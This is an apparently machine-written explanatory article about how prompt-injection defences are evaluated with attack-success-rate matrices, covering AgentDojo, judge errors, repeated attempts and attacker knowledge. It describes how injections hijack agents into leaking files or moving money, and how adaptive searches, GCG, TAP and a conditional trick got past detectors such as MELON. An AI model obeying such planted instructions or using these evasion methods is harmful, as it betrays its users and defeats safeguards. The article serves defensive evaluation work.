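# How realistic attackers, defences and scenarios must be when attack success rates are used to judge defences against prompt injection

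## Prompt injection, its defences and the attack-success-rate matrix

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, so that the model carries them out instead of, or as well as, the user's task. Researchers have proposed many defences and usually measure them by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal was reached. An attack-success-rate matrix is a table of these rates with one row per attack and one column per defence. Whether developers and buyers can take a low rate as a sign that a product is safe to use depends on what the testers let the attacker do, which version of the defence they ran, and how closely their test cases resemble real work.

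### Agents, injections and jailbreaks

An LLM takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is an LLM with tools, which are functions that let it read or change something outside itself, such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works. The user makes a request in ordinary language. The model reasons about it and issues a tool call, a structured command with arguments, such as a search of the inbox for messages from one sender. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

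Prompt injection is possible because an LLM receives its instruction (summarise these reviews) and the data (the reviews) as a single stream of text. LLMs have no formal way of telling the two apart, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues noted in *AgentDojo* (2024). Databases once had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker typed database commands into a form that expected a name or a number. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input goes in. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that this fix does not work for LLMs because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to separate code from data, while natural language has no such grammar.

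In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text that overrides the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a shared document that someone else's agent later reads, usually without that person knowing about the attack. The US AI Safety Institute's *agentdojo inspect* page uses the term "agent hijacking" for a form of indirect injection in which the planted text causes an agent to take harmful actions its user never intended. Because the agent has tools, it can be made to leak a record, delete a file or transfer money from a bank account.

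Injections are hard to identify from the text alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat that sentence as content and not obey it, but if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. A test case therefore has to specify the user's task and the system's rules as well as the planted text.

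Jailbreaks are a related but separate problem. A jailbreak tries to get a model to break its usage policies and produce prohibited content, such as help with a crime. An injection often asks for something permitted, such as forwarding an email, which is harmful because of who wanted it forwarded. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested injected tasks that broke usage policies and others that did not. On Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, the policy-breaking tasks succeeded 13.29% of the time on average and the permitted ones 48.44%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems to protect it much less against requests that look routine.

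### Five families of defence

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) divides defences into prevention and detection, while Ma and colleagues sort them by where in the agent's loop they intervene. The grouping below is based on what the defender has to add or change.

The simplest defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, marks text from outside sources so that the model can recognise it. In the version that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, special symbols surround every tool result, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions between them. A similar defence, the prompt sandwich, repeats the user's request after each tool result. Neither method changes the model, so developers can use them with models they cannot modify.

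A second approach is to fine-tune the model, which means training its weights further. SecAlign does this with inputs containing prompt injections, each paired with a desirable and an undesirable response, and trains the model to prefer the desirable one. This training can affect everything else the model does. Jia and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with SecAlign, and with an earlier method called StruQ, lost a substantial part of their general usefulness.

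Detectors screen what the main model reads without changing the model itself. PromptGuard, for example, is a small language model trained as a classifier on a large collection of attacks. When a detector flags text, the system can remove the text or stop the agent. The typical drawback is false positives, which are clean emails or documents flagged by mistake. Too many of them interrupt legitimate work, and Jia and colleagues warn that operators may end up abandoning the detector.

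Some detectors rely on a secret that the attacker lacks. In known-answer detection, the defender gives a separate model a small task whose answer only the defender knows, such as repeating a particular string, and places the suspect text after it. If the model returns the string, the suspect text has not diverted it, and the system treats the text as clean. A missing string suggests that the text contained an instruction strong enough to displace the task. Chang and colleagues point out that the test misses an injection that activates only under a stated condition, such as the user asking to pay an invoice, if the check does not meet that condition.

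System-level controls limit what the agent can do when an injection fools the model. Progent uses deterministic code to check each tool call against explicit rules before the call takes effect. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers reported a fall in ASR from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the test bed described below. A simpler control, the tool filter, has the model choose the tools it needs before it sees any outside text, so an agent that only has to summarise email cannot send any. Debenedetti and colleagues measured an ASR of 7.5% with this filter, but they also found that in 17% of their test cases the tools needed for the user's task were enough to achieve the attacker's goal. Rules about tool calls also do little against an injection that only changes what the agent reports, such as a false total in the summary of an invoice.

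### AgentDojo and its three measures

AgentDojo appears throughout this literature. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) calls it "a popular testbed", and Ma and colleagues write that most defences have been tested only against the fixed, hand-written injections that come with benchmarks like it. The UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* is a government implementation of the same test bed. Many published ASR figures therefore depend on choices AgentDojo's designers made in 2024.

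The test bed simulates four workplaces, each with invented data, tools, user tasks and attacker goals. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace, and each pair is one security case.

| Setting | What the agent works with | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
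| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Hotels, flights, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The simulated data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or a web page, and the testing software inserts the attack text there. The agent then works on the user's task, making real tool calls that change the simulated data. At the end, a short program checks the agent's output and the state of the environment to see, for instance, whether a payment went out or an email reached a certain address. The designers avoided using another LLM as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

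Two results reported on AgentDojo may come from different sets of cases. *ActGuard* (2026) uses the original 629 cases, whereas *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs. The US AI Safety Institute made its own version by repairing some tasks, removing low-quality ones and adding new attacker goals involving bulk data theft.

Debenedetti and colleagues report three quantities. The ASR is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. For one cell of a matrix, with attack *a* and defence *d*:

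ASR(*a*, *d*) = scenarios in which *a* reaches the attacker's goal against *d* ÷ all scenarios tested

The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each scenario. Utility without attack, which many papers call benign utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without side effects that serve the attacker. With a generic attack and no added defence, GPT-4o had an ASR of 47.7%, a utility without attack of 69.0% and a utility under attack of 50.1%. The ASR and the utility under attack need not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail to complete either the user's task or the attacker's.

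An ASR means little without utility figures, partly because a weak agent can have a low ASR without being secure. In the same 2024 tests, the model Command R+ had an ASR of only 0.95%, which would suggest excellent security, but it completed just 25.4% of user tasks when no attack was present. The tests' designers observed that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked on them.

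A defence can also lower the ASR by stopping the agent from completing its tasks. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 32 AgentDojo tasks, each with two fixed injections, which makes 64 attacked runs. One guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4, but the number of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 23 to 13. A second guard model did better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. A third guard, a fixed list of text patterns, would rank first on ASR alone because it stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard.

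Papers also calculate utility in different ways. AgentDojo divides the number of completed tasks by the total number of tasks. *CounterSteer* (2026) divides it by the number the undefended agent completed without an attack. With the second guard, the agent completed 22 of 32 tasks, and the undefended agent completed 23, so utility is 69% by the first method and 96% by the second. Both methods are reasonable, but their results should not be put in the same column.

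In AgentDojo, utility under attack can also overstate how much utility a defence loses, because an attack can make the user's task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents a case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack.

### An invented example: the email assistant

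In this hypothetical example, a company is preparing to release an email assistant that can search an inbox, read messages, and write and send replies. Its testers write 100 scenarios, each combining a user task, a mailbox full of plausible messages, a place where the attacker can write, and an attacker goal. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of the morning's unread mail. The attacker has sent one of those messages and wants the assistant to forward a confidential contract to an outside address.

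The testers run the scenarios on the assistant with no defence, then with a detector, and then with a fine-tuned model in place of the original. They use three kinds of attack. Fixed templates are injected texts that someone wrote before seeing any of these defences. Transferred attacks are ones that worked against another system, which the testers replay on this one. In the adaptive search, a program revises the injected text in response to what the assistant does, using up to 150 queries per scenario. Since there are 100 scenarios, each count of successes is also a percentage.

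| Attack | No defence | Detector | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Transferred attacks | 35 | 10 | 8 |
| Adaptive search, 150 queries | 90 | 60 | 45 |

If the company published only the first row, a reader would see that the detector prevents 18 of the 20 successful attacks and the fine-tuned model 19, and would reasonably conclude that either defence removes at least nine tenths of the risk. The two defences would look equally good, since they differ by one scenario in a hundred, and the reader might choose between them on price or convenience. The undefended assistant would seem to have only a moderate problem, since it resisted four out of five attacks.

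The bottom row supports none of this. Attacks on the undefended assistant succeed almost every time. The detector prevents a third of those successes and the fine-tuned model prevents half, so the gap between the two defences has grown to 15 scenarios. Only the attacker differs between the three rows. Published results show the same kind of jump. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard, a prompt injection detector, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let through 28.0% once the attack could adapt.

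The third row may not describe the product accurately either, so it is too early to discard the first two. An attacker who makes 150 queries per scenario must be able to try that often and learn what happened each time, and a stranger sending email to someone else's assistant may be unable to do either. Other attackers may have more time and better information than the testers allowed for. The company may also release the assistant with a different detector threshold, or with a confirmation step before it sends anything, and its customers' mailboxes may look nothing like the 100 that the testers wrote. What must be true of the attacker, the defence and the scenarios before a column of this table describes a product in use?

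## What the number in one cell measures

Each figure in the email assistant's table is a count over 100 scenarios that the company's testers wrote. The company needs to know how often a certain kind of attacker would succeed against its customers' mailboxes, which nobody can count before release. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the two using terms from statistics. The quantity the company wants is an estimand, a property of a whole population of possible cases. The measured ASR is an estimate of that quantity, based on the cases that were run.

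Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors use those figures to judge how future patients would fare. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other, a larger trial would not have made the comparison valid, because the estimands (the quantities being estimated) would still differ. The paper argues that comparisons of attack success rates often contain this mistake.

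### The population behind a rate

In this framework, a threat model defines the estimand, which is the quantity an attack success rate is meant to estimate. The threat model has three parts: the criteria for what behaviour counts as a success, the distribution of goals (what attackers want and how common each aim is), and the conditions (the attacker's information, resources and constraints). If a tester changes any of the three, the test measures a different quantity, even on the same software.

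Testers must also decide how to combine several attempts into one verdict. Despite its name, an ASR is usually the share of attacker goals reached, not the share of attack texts that worked. In the bottom row of the email assistant's table, the 90 under "No defence" means the search found at least one working text in each of 90 scenarios, though it may also have sent thousands that failed.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates, and argue that together they are sufficient. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. Using the same procedure for both measurements does not guarantee either requirement, just as an intelligence test does not compare children fairly if some of them do not speak its language. The details also do not all have to match. In the adaptive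 row of the email assistant's table, each defence faces different injected texts, because the search revises them against that defence. The row is still coherent because the search method and the budget of 150 queries stay the same.

All their worked cases are jailbreaks, but the distinction between estimand and estimate also applies to prompt injection, as does the arithmetic of repeated attempts and judge errors below, because neither depends on the attacker's goal. The population changes because the distribution has to cover whole scenarios, not just single requests.

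The attacker's goals can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a jailbreak dataset had labelled as prohibited political activity. Complying with only one would clearly have broken the provider's policy, while seven were borderline and two were permitted. An injection test makes the corresponding error when it counts something the agent would have done anyway as a successful attack. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) excludes any matching behaviour that already appeared in a run without the attack. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks before each run that the attacker's goal is not already met.

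### One attempt and many

Suppose that each attempt at a scenario succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

This grows quickly even when *p* is small, but the rate depends on how *p* varies across scenarios. The table shows two invented populations of scenarios, both with a single-attempt ASR of 1%. In the first, every scenario has *p* = 0.01. In the second, half the scenarios have *p* = 0.02 and the other half cannot be broken.

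| Attempts per scenario | *p* = 0.01 everywhere | *p* = 0.02 in half, 0 in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.8% |
| 150 | 77.9% | 47.6% |

A tester who makes one attempt per scenario cannot tell these two products apart. After 150 attempts per scenario, an attacker succeeds in about 78% of scenarios against one product and 48% against the other, whose rate can never exceed 50%. For any given single-attempt ASR, the rate after many attempts is highest when the weakness is spread evenly across scenarios.

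Published results show both patterns. *On Task, Off Track* reports success rates at one and at three attempts on AgentDyn, another test bed for agents. Against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the rate for injections aimed at a fixed target stayed at 1.0%, so two further attempts succeeded in no new scenarios. The rate for near-target injections that sought an incorrect result rose from 17.0% to 43.4%, close to the 42.8% that the formula gives for equally vulnerable scenarios. The fixed-target figure is based on very few successes, so it is weak evidence that the remaining scenarios are safe.

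When success rates are reported without the number of attempts, one method can look far better than another because it had more attempts. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and reported an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat. An older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), reached 0.31 on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures came from different numbers of attempts. For the new method, the researchers sampled 392 responses per request, 8 under each of 49 settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one. For GCG, they generated a single response after 500 steps of optimisation. A request with only a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The published figures therefore could not show which jailbreak was better. Chouldechova and colleagues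 suggest that a fairer comparison would also have used 392 of the texts GCG produced during its search.

They then tested what ASR repetition alone could achieve. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output highly random, and counted a request as successful if any response was. The ASR was 0.83. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 0.88 on this model and most below 0.6. The judges differed, and the 160 requests included the questionable political ones described above, so 0.83 is not a clean measure of how unsafe the model is, but it is still a baseline that a sophisticated attack should have to beat. The same control would be useful for prompt injection. If the email assistant's testers sent one fixed injection 150 times, they could tell how much of the adaptive search's success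 came from adapting and how much from trying again.

Even the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 mini. One, which makes random small changes to the prompt, had the lower ASR at one attempt but the higher ASR by 15 attempts. To predict how ASR rises with the number of attempts, they assume that *p* varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests on which all *N* attempts fail then falls roughly in proportion to *N*^(−*c*). The constant *c* depends on the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests, and is small when many requests have a *p* close to zero. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted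 the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

Their method assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts, and one whose messages get blocked after the third try will do worse. A published rate should at least come with the number of attempts it covers. The attack resistance rate ARR@k, for example, is the share of scenarios in which the first *k* attempts all fail.

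### When the judge is wrong

Somebody or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. This judge may be a person, a short program or another LLM, and it makes two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it also counts as successes. If the true rate is α, a fraction α of cases are real successes, of which the judge counts the share TPR. The remaining 1 − α are real failures, of which it counts the share FPR. On average, the measured rate is

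E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Two systems with the same true rate can therefore have different measured rates if one system's responses are harder for the judge to classify. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both true rates are 0.5 and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. Those figures fit a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 for the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

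They also cite a jailbreak study in which changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. With a rule-based judge, the rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, they were 64% and 36%.

False positives matter most in cells where the true attack success rate is low. Suppose a defence has a true rate of 1%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02. The measured rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false positives. Halving the true rate to 0.5% would lower the measured rate only to 2.4%, and a defence that stopped every attack would still have a measured rate of 2%.

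Testers can reverse the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction of this kind with a confidence interval, and recommends estimating the judge's error rates from cases that people have labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust a pass mark. With the judge above, a product that must stay below a true rate of 1% has to stay below a measured rate of 2.9%. When the true rate is near zero, however, the correction needs a very precise FPR. If people label 100 attacks that really failed and the judge got two of them wrong, the FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, a range much wider than the rate the testers are trying to measure.

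Repeated attempts make false positives worse, because an attacker who stops at the first output the judge flags may have stopped at a mistake. If a judge with an FPR of 0.02 made independent errors on 150 attempts per scenario, it would report at least one success in 95% of scenarios even if every attack failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence of this effect in jailbreak research, using 6,642 human-labelled outputs. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR was Best-of-N, which samples many variations of a request. Best-of-N had the lowest ASR after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that people had confirmed as harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

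That audit is less informative about successes that judges miss, because people labelled only outputs that an initial judge had already flagged as harmful. This selection also left a high proportion of difficult cases, which may partly explain why the other judges the researchers tested did little better than chance.

### What counts as success for an agent

With agents, a program can often judge whether an attack succeeded, as in AgentDojo, but testers still have to decide what the program should check. In the email assistant scenario with the confidential contract, one tester might count an attack as successful only if the assistant issues a command to forward the right document to the right address. Another might count it as soon as the assistant reads the injected message and decides to forward something. A third might wait until the run ends and check whether the contract has left the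 mailbox. These three methods can give very different success rates for the same assistant.

Requiring an exact match leaves little room for interpretation, but it can miss failures that users would probably care about. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's strict check does not count an attack as successful if the agent tries to follow the attacker's instructions but transfers money to the wrong account. The paper therefore adds a relaxed measure that also counts harmful tool calls with wrong or incomplete details.

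The researchers also found that an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% with its default prompt, but this was not good evidence of security. Records of the runs showed that the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. For their experiments, the researchers used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification, which made these delays less common. An attacker might also have prevented them by supplying the missing details.

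Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, measured how often a model chose a harmful action at a single step. They rebuilt 510 cases from InjecAgent, an older set of injection tests, by combining 30 attacker goals with 17 user contexts. They tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that selects from a list of actions and reports a probability for each, without writing any text. In the main test, Jev received the user's request, the actions already taken and a tool result containing the injected text. It then chose between three actions, one of which was the attacker's. It chose the attacker's action in 9 of the 510 cases, or 1.8%.

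Wu and Lim call this a snapshot and state that choosing the action does not mean completing the harm. A money transfer might first require the agent to look up an account, and the test ends before that lookup could fail. A snapshot can also miss harm, since an agent that makes the right choice at first may follow the injected instructions later in the task. Its advantage is that every case reaches the decision being tested, whatever the agent's other weaknesses.

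Their results also depend on how they combined repeated calls. After an adaptive search, they ran each case five more times and counted it as broken if Jev chose the attacker's action at least three times. By that rule, 18 cases (3.5%) were broken. In 22 cases, Jev chose the attacker's action at least once, so counting any success as a break would have given 4.3%.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) criticised tests of isolated steps and introduced a benchmark in which an agent works through a task on a website. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains, WASP has two attack success rates (ASRs). The intermediate ASR counts runs in which the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and the end-to-end ASR counts runs in which it completes that task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) found intermediate rates of up to 52.8% for conventional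 web agents, but end-to-end rates of no more than 5.6%. When *ceLLMate* (2025) repeated WASP, the end-to-end ASR was below 17% for OpenAI's o1 and below 7% for the other models.

Two papers can both report results on WASP but measure different things. *AgentWatcher* (2026) scores only the model's output at the step where it receives the injected instruction, and uses an LLM judge to decide whether the attack succeeded. Its figures are intermediate rates, which are not comparable with end-to-end rates from another paper.

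The end-to-end rate is closer to the harm that a particular version of a product would cause. But it also credits the defence for attacks that failed only because the agent wasn't capable enough, as when weak models in AgentDojo accepted an injection but couldn't carry it out. If the developer later installs a more capable model, those attacks may succeed even though the defence hasn't changed. The intermediate rate gives earlier warning of this risk but overstates the current harm, so a buyer needs both rates.

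Even a completed effect needs a precise definition. Huang and colleagues require the attacker's change to be in place when the run ends, and they separately record changes that were made and then undone. This works well for an altered account setting, but less well for a confidential file that the agent shares with an attacker and then makes private again, because the attacker may already have copied it.

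*BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares attacker goals that only affect the agent's answer with goals that require changing the application's state, allowing up to 64 attempts at each task. Against Sonnet 5, the answer-only goals succeeded 40.57% of the time and the state-changing goals 7.90%. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 81.43% and 28.52%, while Kimi K2 was above 90% on both. Sonnet 5's overall rate of 30.66% therefore depends heavily on how many goals of each kind the testers included.

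When an attack has several stages, researchers can measure how often each stage succeeds among the cases that passed the earlier ones, then multiply the rates. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) does this for attacks that plant false information in an agent's long-term memory. The attack has to get the information stored, and the agent has to retrieve it later and then use it. Suppose the first stage succeeds in 60% of cases, the second in 50% of those, and the third in 40% of what remains. The end-to-end rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. A paper that reported only the last stage would give 40% for the same attack.

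Readers also need to check which runs are in the denominator. *On Task, Off Track* counts only the injected positions that the agent reached, so runs in which the agent never read the attacker's text do not lower its rates. *Heads of Security* (2026) stops any run that exceeds 12,288 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and scores both the user's task and the attacker's as failures. A fixed limit is reasonable, but a defence could lower its ASR just by making the agent's runs longer. The main sign of this would be an accompanying fall in utility.

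### Reading down a column

A column of a matrix shows one defence under several attacks, so giving the defence a single score means combining the rates. The score can be their mean, their maximum, or the union, which is the share of scenarios that at least one attack broke. The fine-tuned model's column contains 1, 8 and 45. Its mean is 18 and its maximum is 45. Its union is at least 45, because the adaptive search alone broke that many scenarios, and at most 1 + 8 + 45 = 54, if no two attacks broke the same scenario.

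| Summary | Detector | Fine-tuned model | The attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24 | 18 | Picks one of the three attacks at random |
| Maximum | 60 | 45 | Uses the strongest attack everywhere |
| Union | 60 to 72 | 45 to 54 | Tries all three in every scenario |

Few real attackers choose an attack at random, and testers can easily lower the mean by adding weak attacks. If they added three more sets of old templates that each broke one scenario, the fine-tuned model's mean would fall from 18 to 9.5 with no change to the product. Adding an attack cannot lower the maximum or the union. The maximum suits an attacker who has to settle on one method, while the union suits one who can keep trying different methods. The union assumes a larger budget than any single row, since the attacker runs all the attacks.

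The InjecAgent benchmark has a base version of each injection and an enhanced version that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. *Meta-SecAlign* reports whichever attack success rate is higher. This is sensible because the enhanced version is not always stronger. Against Jev, Wu and Lim measured a success rate of 1.8% with the base version and 0% with the enhanced one, so a matrix with only the enhanced attack would have shown no successes.

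The maximum is biased upward when testers choose the best attack and report its rate on the same scenarios, because some of that attack's lead may be luck. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this kind of rate from one measured on new cases. Wu and Lim checked for luck in individual responses by making fresh calls after their search. One case that passed this check halfway through the search failed it at the end.

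Calculating the exact union requires records of which scenarios each attack broke. Most published tables contain only percentages, from which a reader can calculate only the range in the table above. *Hidden in Memory* avoids the problem by counting a case as injected if any variant in a family of attacks stores a false memory. It divides by the number of cases, not attempts, so adding weak variants does not dilute the rate.

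### What a small sample can show

Even with a correct judge and a well-chosen summary, the measured rate has sampling error. A defence that lets through no attacks in 80 scenarios may still have a true attack success rate above zero. If the true rate is α, the attack fails in all 80 scenarios with probability (1 − α)^80. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an α of about 3.7%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. To bring the limit below 1%, the testers would need 299 scenarios without a successful attack. The limit applies only to the attack they used and to scenarios like the ones they sampled.

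The top row of the email assistant's table shows 2 successes against the detector and 1 against the fine-tuned model, which is no evidence that either is better. In the bottom row, the gap is 15 scenarios out of 100. If the testers had used a separate random sample for each defence, the 95% interval for the true difference would run from about 1 to 29 percentage points. But they ran both defences on the same scenarios, so they can compare the outcomes scenario by scenario, which usually gives a narrower interval.

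These calculations treat each scenario as an independent draw, but in many benchmarks the scenarios are related. AgentDojo, for example, builds its 629 security cases from only 27 attacker goals. If an agent always refuses to send money to a stranger, the attacks in every case with that goal will fail for the same reason.

Wu and Lim allowed for this by resampling whole attacker goals and whole user contexts when they calculated their interval. For 9 successes in 510 cases, their interval was 0.0% to 6.3%. Treating the cases as independent would have given roughly 0.9% to 3.3%. The wider interval is easier to believe because a single goal involving an emergency dispatch accounted for all the successes in their repeated tests of fixed injections.

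The same problem affects the result of zero in 80. Suppose the testers had built those scenarios by combining 8 attacker goals with 10 user tasks, and whether an attack worked depended entirely on the goal. They would then have only 8 independent results, and the upper limit on the true rate would be about 31%.

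## What the attacker knows, sees and can write

More, and more varied, scenarios make a measured rate more precise, but the rate still describes only the attacker that the testers used. Someone attacking the email assistant might have the model's weights or only be able to read its replies. They might know that a detector screens incoming mail, or that the user is about to ask for a summary of the morning's messages. They might learn after each attempt how the assistant responded. They might be able to send a new message but not alter the contract already in the mailbox.

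An attacker has five separate properties: access to the model, knowledge of the defence, knowledge of the user's task and environment, feedback, and write access. Papers often merge several of them under one word, such as "adaptive". *Indirect Prompt Injections*, for example, uses an LLM to write the attacks and gives it a description of the defence, details of the agent's tools, earlier attacks that worked or failed against that defence, and the defence's response to the last attempt. A successful attack shows that this combination was enough, but not whether an attacker without the description, or without the responses, would have failed.

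### Access to the model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access to scores, the attacker sends inputs and sees the model's probabilities for possible outputs. With black-box access to outputs alone, the attacker sees only the finished text. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Qwen3-4B, but OpenAI keeps those of GPT-5 private.

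Attackers may gain little in practice from more access, even though it should make an attack easier. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared a white-box and a black-box method on 80 AgentDojo pairs of user task and attacker goal. The white-box method was GCG, the older jailbreak from the comparison above, adapted to injections. It places 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, then uses gradients to pick replacements for these tokens that make the agent more likely to say it will comply. The black-box method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), has one LLM write injections in ordinary language and another score the agent's responses, then develops the best-scoring attempts further. When both methods prepared a separate injection for each pair, GCG had an ASR of 23.0% on Qwen3-4B and TAP had 44.6%.

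The gradients themselves seem to have contributed little. On two of AgentDojo's four workplaces, a version of GCG that proposed replacement tokens at random had an ASR of about 33%, compared with about 25% for the version that used gradients.

GCG had an attack success rate below 1% against GPT-5. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, cite this result as evidence that methods of this kind are less effective on larger and more recent models. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not have GPT-5's weights, so they had to prepare the injections on small open models and replay them against GPT-5. The test shows that those injections did not transfer to GPT-5, but not what an attacker with GPT-5's weights would achieve.

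Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. Yet their own gradient attack had a 96% success rate against RPO, a prompt-based defence against jailbreaks, so the method can be strong in some settings. Even so, a matrix in which the only optimised attack is GCG, a gradient attack, may understate what an attacker with less access can do.

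### Knowledge of the defence

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. A design is hard to keep secret because many people have to know it, and a leak exposes every system that uses it. A key is easier to protect, and its owner can change it. Security researchers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. It suits prompt injection defences well because researchers publish many of them as papers with code. Nasr and colleagues also adopt it because a test should measure the strength of the defence, not the limits of the attacker.

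The detector MELON depends on something that the attacker is supposed not to know. It runs the agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task, which is to summarise the tool results from the first run. If the agent repeats any of its tool calls, the user's request is unlikely to be the cause, so MELON flags the tool results as containing an injection. To evade MELON, an injection has to take effect in the first run but not in the second.

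Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with an automated search. Without any information about MELON, the search reached an ASR of 76% because it came across texts that happened to work only in the normal run. When the search was given full knowledge of the MELON paper and implementation, it quickly found a general solution, adding a condition that told the agent to disregard the injection when summarising, and the ASR rose to 95%.

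When the attacker knew MELON's design, the share of scenarios in which MELON withstood the attack fell from 24% to 5%. But MELON had already failed in 76% of scenarios while its design was secret, so a company could not have relied on secrecy anyway. The comparison covers only one defence on one model. The attacker who didn't know the design could still test texts against the defended agent, so 76% is not the success rate for an attacker with neither knowledge nor feedback.

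The dummy task could be treated as MELON's key, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows to stay secret. MELON could, for instance, choose a new dummy task for each check. This would stop an injection that only checks for a summary task. It would probably not stop an attacker who knew the user's real task, because that attacker could write an injection that takes effect only during that task, whatever the dummy task was.

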